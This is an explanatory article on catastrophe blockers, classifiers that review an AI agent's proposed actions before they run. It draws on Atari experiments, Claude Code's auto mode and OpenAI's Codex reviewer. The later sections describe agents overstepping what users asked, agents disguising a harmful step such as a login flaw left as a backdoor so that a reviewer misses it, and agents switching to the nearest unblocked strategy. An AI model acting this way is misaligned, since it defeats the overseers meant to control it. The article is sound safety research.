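# Can catastrophe blocking work when overseers cannot evaluate an agent's actions?

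## What is a catastrophe blocker, and what does it need from its overseer?

A catastrophe blocker is a safety component that checks each action an AI agent proposes before the action takes effect. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a task. The blocker stops an action only if it would lead to a catastrophe, an outcome so bad that it must not happen even once. It allows actions that are merely clumsy, wasteful or mistaken.

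Checking beforehand matters because some harm is permanent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes agents whose errors have harmful or irreversible consequences, and argues that reviewing their outputs does not reliably catch those errors. An agent that learns by trial and error poses a further problem, because it typically has to cause an accident, or nearly cause one, before it learns to avoid them.

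Existing blockers rely on an overseer, which is a person, model or team, to judge which actions count as catastrophic. This works as long as the overseer can tell a catastrophic action from a harmless one. But an agent that plans better than its overseer may propose an action whose consequences the overseer cannot work out, and it is unclear how the blocker should then decide whether to allow it.

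### How a blocker handles a proposed action

In a self-driving car, the agent is the program that drives. The state is the situation at a given moment, including the car's position and speed, the road, and the people nearby. An action is something the program can do next, such as braking or steering left. The reward is a number that scores how well the drive is going, for instance by how quickly the passenger gets home. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose actions that earn more reward over time.

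Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, add a blocker to this loop. At each step, a human overseer observes the current state *s* and the proposed action *a*. If the pair (*s*, *a*) is harmless, *a* goes ahead. If it is catastrophic, the overseer replaces *a* with a safe fallback action *a\**, and the agent receives a penalty instead of the reward it would have earned. For example, if the driving program proposes to accelerate towards a crossing with a child on it, the car brakes instead and the program loses points. The penalty gives the agent a reason to stop proposing catastrophic actions. Blocking protects the child while the agent is learning, and continues to do so if the agent later forgets what it learned.

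Nobody can watch every step of a training run that is millions of steps long. Saunders and colleagues therefore stored each state and action along with the overseer's decision, and trained a second program to imitate those decisions. This program, a learned blocker, scores every proposed action and stops those that score above a threshold.

A blocker's miss rate is the share of catastrophic actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces misses but increases false alarms. A blocker that stops everything has a miss rate of zero but is useless. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it gradually until the agent can learn its task.

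Catastrophe blocking tolerates false alarms because misses are much worse, and because a small miss rate can still leave a large risk. Suppose an agent proposes *n* catastrophic actions and the blocker misses each one independently with probability *m*. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a miss rate of one in a thousand and a thousand catastrophic proposals, this chance is about 63%. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because an agent that finds one gap in the blocker may keep using it.

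The fallback action needs thought too. Braking is usually safe for a car, though less so on a motorway with a lorry close behind. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (Alignment Research Center, 2024) notes that filtering a system's actions in a high-stakes situation could itself be catastrophic if no safe fallback exists.

How much an overseer needs to understand also depends on how late the catastrophe can be prevented. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if a change of course just beforehand would prevent it, and they limited their experiments, on Atari video games, to catastrophes of this kind. The overseer then only has to see that something terrible is about to happen and name an action that averts it, which takes no skill at the task. Other catastrophes follow from a decision made long before. To stop one of those, the overseer has to understand the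 environment much better, well enough to recognise the bad decision when the agent makes it.

### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

Saunders and colleagues define catastrophic actions as those the human overseer deems "unacceptable under any circumstances", even at the start of training. For example, a self-driving car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it may never hit a pedestrian. They deliberately did not formalise the concept further, leaving the overseer to decide which actions qualify.

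Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center, had defined a catastrophe differently in 2016, as an event that we would refuse to accept even once. His example is also a car, one that speeds up to 65 miles an hour on a residential street and hits a pedestrian. The Alignment Research Center calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, and it sets a much higher threshold. Destroying all life on Earth qualifies, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is only undesirable.

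How high to set the bar depends partly on what the blocker is for. The more important difference between the definitions is whether they allow the overseer to be wrong. Suppose the agent maintains the software for a fleet of cars and proposes an update that will disable the brakes on the first very cold day of winter. The overseer reads the update and sees nothing wrong. By the definition in *Trial without Error*, the update is not catastrophic, because the overseer did not deem it unacceptable. By Christiano's definition, and by the Alignment Research Center's if enough people are at risk, the update is catastrophic and the overseer missed it.

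A blocker's miss rate depends on how catastrophe is defined. If an action is catastrophic only when the overseer judges it so, no catastrophe can go unrecognised, and a learned blocker that imitates the overseer perfectly has a miss rate of zero. But if catastrophes are events in the world and the overseer recognises only 90% of the actions that cause them, the same blocker lets 10% through, and more training data of the same kind will not help.

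The verdict definition made sense for the Atari games. The researchers had specified in advance which on-screen events counted as catastrophes, so they could check the blocker against the game as well as against the overseer. Nobody will have such a check for the fleet update until winter.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines catastrophe without reference to an overseer, by comparing an agent's performance with two values. The first, baseline value, is how well things would go, by the preferences of the agent's designer, if nobody deployed the agent. Performance below the baseline is harmful but not necessarily catastrophic, since a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below it. The second, orthogonal value, is usually much lower. It is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, which corresponds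 roughly to a world without the benefits that past human effort has built up. The further an agent's performance drops from baseline value towards orthogonal value, the more catastrophic it is.

This definition depends on human preferences but not on the human ability to foresee consequences. An overseer who blocks an action normally supplies both a forecast (this car will hit that child) and a value judgement (that must not happen). The overseer of the fleet update can make the value judgement, since she would be horrified by a thousand cars without brakes, but she does not see that the update would lead to that. The definition from Marklund and colleagues separates forecasts from value judgements, but it is not enough for a blocker. It describes an agent's expected performance over the whole course of events, while a blocker needs a yes or no about one proposed action before anything has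 happened.

The Alignment Research Center faces the same gap in its research, which aims to estimate how often an AI system would behave catastrophically. It estimates the probability that a catastrophe detector fires, so the estimate leaves out any kind of catastrophe the detector fails to recognise. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one of the center's researchers wrote that the agenda still lacked, among other things, a mathematical account of which behaviour to reward, and considered this the most neglected part of the agenda.

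### Learning with catastrophes

Christiano's definition came with a model of how a system might learn to avoid catastrophes altogether. An agent acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript, which is the full sequence of the agent's observations and actions. During training, an oracle can label any transcript as catastrophic or not. In the simplest case, the oracle is a quality analyst who reads the transcript. The oracle can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the agent has done anything in the world.

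The oracle should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that we have a right to expect the agent to cope with them. Without the condition about decisions, the problem would have no solution. If an accident alone were enough, every way of driving would count as catastrophic, because in some possible environment a pedestrian would end up in front of the car whatever the car did. Christiano assumes that some policies (rules for choosing actions) never produce a catastrophic transcript, no matter what happens in the world.

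Once the agent is deployed, it cannot consult the oracle, because there is no time to wait for an analyst. The learning method then has two measures of performance, the probability of a catastrophic failure and the total reward the agent collects if no such failure occurs. A single catastrophic transcript counts as failure of the whole effort. The goal is to earn as much reward as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

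One way to attempt this is to give the agent a learned blocker, used in place of the missing oracle. The blocker's misses raise the probability of failure, and its false alarms reduce the reward.

If the oracle would answer any number of questions, the problem would be easy in principle. Before each episode, we could search through every possible environment and run the agent in it. Whenever we found a catastrophic transcript, we would add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. For a competent learner, this process provably ends. But the number of environments is exponentially large, so in practice a second AI system has to search for situations in which the agent fails. This is called adversarial training, and it doesn't guarantee that the second system will find every such situation that arises in the real world.

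A faster search would not solve another problem, which Christiano himself raised. A human can serve as the oracle for a weak AI system, but a powerful one might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge. The training process would then label those transcripts acceptable and could still finish, producing an agent that avoids only what the oracle labels catastrophic.

Christiano's answer was that the judge should be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the agent in training and can find out whatever the agent knows about how good or bad a proposed action is. He calls the second requirement informed oversight. Both requirements are demanding. The first is especially hard to meet for the most capable system in existence, because its developers have no stronger system to put on the team.

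### Stakes and ease of oversight

Christiano later split the alignment problem by stakes, which helps to place catastrophe blocking. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average matters, over a period longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In his formal version, the system's total shortfall against a well-aligned one should grow no faster than *ρk*√*T*, where *T* is the number of decisions, *ρ* is the largest loss any one decision can cause, and *k* is the number of decisions that pass before retraining catches up. The shortfall per decision is then about *ρk*/√*T*, so a hundred times as many decisions make the average shortfall ten times smaller. The bound is meaningful only while *ρk* is small compared with everything at stake, so it gives no assurance when one decision can destroy most of what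 we care about.

Oversight can be difficult even when the stakes are low. In the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Daniel Filan gives the example of a company that hires a robot as its chief executive. The board wants to reward decisions that are good for long-run profit, but it can't make those decisions itself or be sure that it is evaluating them correctly. Ziegler, a researcher from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, replies that people could judge many such decisions fairly well if they could look years ahead and nothing were optimising against their judgement in the meantime.

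*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Redwood Research, 2022) studies the reverse case, in which oversight is easy but the stakes are high, meaning that a single failure could be catastrophic. The paper uses an injury in a story as a stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model had to continue a piece of fiction without hurting any of the characters, and a filter had to reject any continuation in which someone was hurt. An ordinary reader can usually tell whether that happened. The task is hard because the filter must miss almost no injuries, and human readers are too slow and expensive to check every sentence.

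| | Oversight is easy | Oversight is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes are low | People notice mistakes, and retraining corrects them before the damage adds up | Christiano's low-stakes case: no single decision matters much, but people struggle to tell good decisions from bad ones |
| Stakes are high | The case studied by Redwood Research: one failure could be catastrophic, and a person can recognise it | One failure could be catastrophic, and the overseer may not recognise it |

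Redwood provisionally assumed that techniques for the two simplified cases would combine into a solution for the case where stakes are high and oversight is hard. Ziegler also describes this to Filan as a hope. Combining them is less straightforward than it looks in the table. Methods for low stakes can rely on correcting the system after it has done something wrong, and methods for easy oversight can rely on correct labels. A blocker for the remaining case can rely on neither, so it needs a correct verdict on an action the first time, before anyone has observed the action's effects.

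That case may also be where the worst catastrophes lie. In an earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If it acted at random it would do little damage, because even writing a change that the engineers accept takes competence. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that pursues a fixed goal defined by outcomes becomes catastrophic when it is capable enough, although simple or random behaviour in the same setting is safe. This is a problem for a blocker because the skill an agent needs to cause such a catastrophe is much the same skill that makes its code difficult for the engineers to assess.

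## How well do blockers work when the overseer can recognise the danger?

Blockers are most likely to work when the overseer can recognise every catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues tested this case in 2017 on Atari video games. By 2026, AI companies had put blockers into products that write and run code, and the companies and outside researchers have published miss rates for these blockers.

### The Atari experiments

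Saunders and colleagues trained agents on three games and chose one catastrophe for each. In Pong, where the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, the catastrophe was moving the paddle into a zone at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the player's own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where the player is a bird fleeing from a coyote, it was losing a life on the first level.

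Two of the researchers acted as the overseer. For 4.5 hours they watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked each catastrophic action. They then paused the game, trained a small image-recognition network on their stored decisions, and set its blocking threshold at a level they hoped would miss no catastrophic actions. The network then did the blocking while the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

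In Pong and Space Invaders, the overseen agents learned to play well and caused no catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe attempted by agents that had played no part in its training, including an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

A penalty without blocking did not prevent every catastrophe. In a comparison run of Pong, the agent lost more points for a catastrophe than it could ever win back, but none of its actions were blocked. It learned to avoid the zone most of the time but never completely stopped entering it. The cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old lessons as it trains on new experience. An agent that stays out of the zone no longer experiences the penalty for entering it. Even after an agent had mastered Pong,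 its probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. The agent stopped attempting catastrophic actions only when the researchers switched off learning and made it always pick its top-rated action. An agent that keeps learning therefore needs its blocker permanently.

Blocking worked less well in Road Runner, where the agent can score more by dying. If it dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where scoring is easier than on the second. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for about 16 million frames. Then the agent happened to find another way. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The blocker did not stop this, presumably because the position looked unlike the others on screen, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no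 blocker.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained the blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. That is one-fiftieth of the rate for an agent without oversight (0.005), but still about a hundred deaths in every million frames. Any of the overseers would have seen those deaths coming, but the blocker missed them because it had learned only part of what the overseers knew.

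All three catastrophes were locally avoidable, so the experiments didn't test how well a blocker would work against a danger that begins long before the harm. Losing a point in Pong, for example, often follows from a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier.

### What an overseer's time costs

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human labour a learned blocker needs:

*C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*

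Here *C* is the total time the overseer spends, *t* is the time needed to judge one observation, *ρ* is the number of observations the overseer must look at for each catastrophic one, and *N* is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs for training. In Pong, *t* was 0.8 seconds, *ρ* was 166 and *N* was 120, so *C* was 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

*N*, the number of examples needed, was low because the catastrophe was simple, and *ρ*, the number of frames per example, was low because an untrained agent often enters the zone. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to stay away, and *ρ* rose to around 100,000. If the overseer had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. So the better an agent behaves, the longer a person must watch it to train its blocker. More varied games need even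 more oversight. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a character can die by falling from ledges in many different rooms, the researchers estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges, and that overseeing it would take a person at least a year.

Proposals for reducing the overseer's workload include using agents that seek out catastrophes early in training, and calling the overseer only when the agent is in an unfamiliar situation. The second proposal needs a program that decides when to call. Building that program is as hard as the original problem, because it must never overlook a new kind of danger.

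Language models have since reduced the need for labelled examples. A model trained on millions of pages about software can identify deleting a company's database as harmful without 120 labelled examples, and its developers can describe what to block in ordinary English.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, reads and edits a user's files and runs commands on their computer. At first it asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file, and users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes an alternative in which a language model reviews the agent's actions before they take effect.

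Many actions skip this review. The agent can read and search files freely, and it can edit files inside the project folder, since the user can inspect and undo such edits later. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands (instructions typed to the operating system) and requests to websites. The classifier works in two stages:

- A fast filter answers yes or no without any reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it finds nothing wrong, the action goes ahead.
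- If the filter flags the action, the model looks at the same material again, reasons through it step by step, and makes the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into approving an action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them.

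The blocker in the Atari experiments learned the overseer's judgement from thousands of individual decisions, whereas the one in auto mode is given written rules. By default, these rules block more than twenty kinds of action, such as mass-deleting cloud storage or disabling logs, and users can add their own. In place of a blocked action, the agent receives a refusal with a reason, and it usually then finds another way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks the user.

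Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier stopped 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed nine of the 52 overeager ones (17%). With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The fast filter on its own missed only 6.6% but had a false alarm rate of 8.5%. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions, whereas Saunders and colleagues set their threshold to avoid misses first. If an agent proposes four dangerous actions and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 24% with the filter alone and 53% with both stages. That may be a sensible trade for a coding assistant whose mistakes are mostly repairable, but it would be a poor one for a catastrophe blocker.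 Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the agent runs a command that overwrites the project's shared history, which the user never agreed to. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

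Consent matters for most of what a coding agent does. For example, deleting a folder is fine if the user wants it gone. Consent should matter much less for a catastrophe, which is unacceptable whoever asks for it. Anthropic has since moved in this direction for one kind of harm. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier should never approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, even if the user requests it. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

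### How well people review routine actions

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026, after a study that compared it with human review. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the on-screen text of one ordinary permission request to show a clearly dangerous command, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command shown could not run, because only the text had changed.

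The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after fifty or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked only 6 that the classifier approved. Adding a similar human reviewer after the classifier would therefore have raised the number of commands blocked from 937 to 943. If the testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, rather than 6. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some commands were hard for both.

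Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in the announcement that made the product the default. The testers also worked in a practice environment, with no code of their own to lose, and an engineer guarding a live database would presumably read more carefully. Still, the engineer would have to be much more careful to close a gap between 14% and 89%.

The company also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a language model graded the harm.

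Outside researchers have found that people do better than 13.6% when they expect trouble, but still not well. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach.

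Another group in Yan's study could set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of consequence. They blocked about 20 percentage points less. Most of them chose "ask" for almost every type, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions when the agent requested them. These actions were mild and some looked helpful, so approving them was not always careless. For example, nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight.

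Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better information helps reviewers spot unsafe requests. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file with an innocent name, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file looks harmless, so the reviewer can only spot the problem by connecting the request to the earlier copying. Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

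| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

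Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Arranging the facts better may also have helped, but the effect is uncertain. The adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they used the best screen or the plain log.

Differences in how often dangerous requests appear may explain much of the gap between these studies and Anthropic's. When half the requests are dangerous, a reviewer has a reason to read each one. Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous request among dozens of routine ones, which is closer to how people use coding agents. When danger is this rare, asking for approval more often can backfire, because each routine request uses up attention that the reviewer will need for a dangerous one later. *Oversight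 Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention runs down with use, and finds that safety peaks when the blocker refers only some actions to the reviewer.

People also stop requiring approval altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information, typically because it showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

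This matters for any learned blocker that copies human decisions. One that perfectly imitated Anthropic's testers would let through 86% of the dangerous commands. Saunders and colleagues could train on their own decisions because they had watched every frame for a single danger. Clicks on a permission screen are much poorer data. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, and that developers should not assume it means the user wants the same decision in future.

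### Tests by outsiders and figures from OpenAI

The AI company OpenAI offers a similar blocker for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits the files it can change and keeps it off the network. A second agent reviews only Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, the reviewer received 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of those 7 cases.

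OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager behaviour, a miss rate of about 10%. Anthropic's miss rate was 17%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Anthropic used different cases, which were real. OpenAI also reports that its reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. Users approve requests readily, so some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct refusals. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security and is not a defence against a scheming model, which could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

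Attackers who search for gaps test a blocker more harshly than ordinary use does. Anthropic had the safety organisation Apollo Research attack auto mode with artificial cases. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again. Across all the attacks, including a set Anthropic never had access to, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or file to hijack the agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without auto mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for it to prevent. A blocker's effect is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without a reviewer and 5.83% of the time with one.

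Auto mode did much worse in a test that Anthropic did not design. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because the classifier never checks edits inside the project folder, which made up more than a third of all the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did check, the classifier still missed 70.3% of those that went too far, and it stopped 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the difference in tasks, since they chose theirs to be ambiguous. Anthropic had already found that ambiguity about permission was the classifier's main weakness.

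A blocker can also fail because it isn't given the information that would reveal the danger. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old files and rebuilds a program. A separate file in each project determines what the command deletes, so a blocker that reads only the command cannot tell whether it will delete temporary files or the source code.

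Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each paired with a harmless task that used the same request and command. They ran auto mode with other companies' models as the agent and the classifier, so the results are better evidence about its design than about the product Anthropic sells. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. They then replaced the classifier with their own system, which runs each command in a sealed copy of the project, records what changes, and shows a short report to the same model. With this system, harm occurred in 6.9% of the dangerous tasks.

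Making the model stricter did not make up for the lack of a report. In a separate setup, the same model without the report was strict enough to cut harm to 17.6%, but it also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, harm fell to 7.8% and false alarms to 1.0%. This is encouraging for dangers that an overseer would recognise if they could see them, but the harm has to show up during the trial run. Wu and colleagues note that a program may behave differently at another time or in another environment. A software update that disables a car's brakes on the first very cold day would pass a trial run in July.

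### What a test with known answers can measure

In each of these experiments, someone knew which actions the blocker should catch. Saunders and colleagues decided in advance which events on the screen were catastrophes. The vendor in Anthropic's study inserted the dangerous command, and Wu and colleagues wrote the harmful code. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came from real work, but they were included in the test because an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterwards.

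Tests like these can show whether a reviewer is paying attention. Most of Anthropic's testers would presumably have recognised the dangerous command if they had read it properly. The tests can also show whether a blocker generalises, meaning whether it applies what its overseer knows to situations outside its training. The Road Runner blocker failed to generalise at the top of the screen. More training data, better information and an automated reviewer that doesn't get tired all help with such failures, and the figures measure how much.

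But testers can label an action in the test set as dangerous only if they have already recognised the danger. A harmful action that everyone overlooked would more likely end up among the ordinary ones. If the brake-disabling update had been among the 10,000 routine actions that Anthropic used to measure false alarms, and the classifier had allowed it, the test would have counted that as a correct decision.

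## Why might an overseer fail to recognise a catastrophic action?

A blocker can pass every test its developers set and still allow the catastrophes that none of them would recognise. Sceptics of catastrophe blocking expect this gap to widen as agents become more capable. Their argument runs:

1. A blocker inherits its overseer's judgement. It stops an action only if the overseer, or a model trained on the overseer's decisions, would judge that action catastrophic.
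2. If an agent is more capable than its overseer, some of the catastrophic actions available to it will look harmless to the overseer.
3. The agent will be drawn to such actions, and so will propose them more often than chance would suggest.
4. Therefore blocking fails where it matters most, with the agents that can cause the worst catastrophes.

Premise 1 describes how people have built blockers so far, and a different design might make it false. Premises 2 and 3 are predictions that researchers have begun to test.

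### Five ways a catastrophe can look harmless

The overseer may lack a fact needed to foresee the harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines asking someone from the tenth century how people in the twentieth might cool a house. She could suggest building it somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but she would not think of an air conditioner. Even with a complete blueprint, she would not expect the machine to cool anything, because she doesn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, calls an agent "strongly" uncontainable when it knows facts we don't and can use them in strategies that we wouldn't recognise in advance as successful.

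An overseer can also miss a catastrophic action because nobody yet knows that it is harmful. In the 1930s, manufacturers of cooling equipment adopted chlorofluorocarbons because these gases were neither toxic nor flammable. Chemists did not discover until the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons destroy the ozone layer. A reviewer in 1935 could have understood exactly how an air conditioner worked and still been unable to foresee this damage.

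Some plans are too long to check, even if the overseer could judge any single part. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studthe similar job of checking research reports written by AI systems. Verifying one claim can take hours, and one report may contain hundreds of claims. At two hours each, 300 claims would take one person fifteen working weeks. An agent that rewrites a power grid's control software might submit a plan of that size every day, with one dangerous step somewhere in it.

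The harm may also arrive late or indirectly. The fleet update, for example, does no harm until winter. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, points out that an agent's actions can have effects that never appear in the code it produces. An agent might install a software package to run a test and delete it afterwards. The finished code would be clean, but the package's installer could already have copied the company's passwords to a stranger.

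AI reviewers have trouble with long and indirect cases. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI code reviewers and found that they missed more bugs in larger changes. Their odds of finding a bug were about 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required running the code or knowing the rest of the project.

In other cases the harm builds up over many steps, none of which is catastrophic on its own. Christiano describes a world so full of safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people did not understand the pieces. For example, an agent that manages a country's emergency medicines might reduce the stock by 0.1% a day to save on storage. After 1,000 days, only 37% would be left for the next epidemic. A blocker that correctly judged each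 reduction on its own would have allowed them all. Overseers could notice the decline by tracking the total stock, but they would have to think of doing so.

Lastly, an agent may choose an action because it looks harmless. Suppose an agent working on a bank's software wants to keep its access to the payment system after the project ends. It could create a new administrator account, which a reviewer would notice, or leave a flaw in the login code that looks like an ordinary slip. If the agent can predict what the reviewer will notice, it will leave the flaw. The reviewer's success rate on accidental flaws is then weak evidence of how often she will catch this agent.

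More time would help an overseer with the long plan, and perhaps with the medicines, but the tenth-century reader could study the blueprint for the rest of her life and still not understand it.

### Why more labels do not help

Developers usually respond to a blocker's mistakes by collecting more labelled examples. Better labels fixed most of the Road Runner blocker's misses because the overseers could foresee those deaths. Labels cannot fix a miss if the overseer would also fail to recognise the action as catastrophic.

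Suppose the overseer recognises 90% of catastrophic actions, and her learned blocker reproduces a share *q* of those correct refusals. If it blocks no other catastrophes, its miss rate is 1 − 0.9*q*. With few labels, *q* might be 0.8 and the miss rate 28%. Many more labels might raise *q* to 0.99 and lower the miss rate to 10.9%, but even a perfect copy would miss 10%. The overseer labels that 10% harmless in the training data, so extra examples of them only make the blocker more confident in allowing them. A poor copy might block one of them by accident.

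Adding overseers helps if they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10% of catastrophes independently, and either can block an action, together they miss 1%. Nine such reviewers would miss one in a billion. But if the danger depends on a fact that none of them knows, all nine will miss it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a panel of nine AI judges that made the same errors so often that it was worth only about two independent votes. If the nine reviewers shared errors that often, their combined miss rate would be closer to 1% than to one in a billion.

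Labels based on results would avoid the limit. If engineers put one updated car in a cold chamber and its brakes fail, the overseer learns something she could not see in the code. This works when the harm first appears on a small scale or when someone thinks of the right trial, but not when the first occurrence is the full-scale catastrophe.

The limit is also less strict when the blocker is a language model, because it has learned from the writing of millions of people. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did, so it was not limited to what those testers would have caught. Researchers who study weak-to-strong generalisation similarly ask whether a capable model can outperform the weaker supervisor whose labels it learned from. But if nobody has ever recognised a danger, a language model has read no descriptions of it and would have to work it out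 for itself.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

An agent that searches for high-scoring plans moves on to its next-best plan when a blocker stops its preferred one. The next-best plan is often a close variant that keeps what made the first plan score well but lacks the feature that triggered the block. Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy.

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko gave an early example in a naval war game around 1981. The rules required each fleet to hold some of its tonnage back from battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line, which the rules allowed but players had rarely done. The organisers made swapping slower from 1982, but their rule changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One favoured a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not slow the rest of the fleet.

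This problem arises only when an agent searches for ways to reach a goal in a domain with more possible plans than anyone can list. It does not arise in noughts and crosses, where we can check every move. The next-best plan is also not always dangerous, and Codex often found a safer way to continue after OpenAI's reviewer refused an action. But if an agent keeps proposing variants of a catastrophic plan, the blocker stops only those the overseer would recognise as catastrophic, so the agent can still carry out the others.

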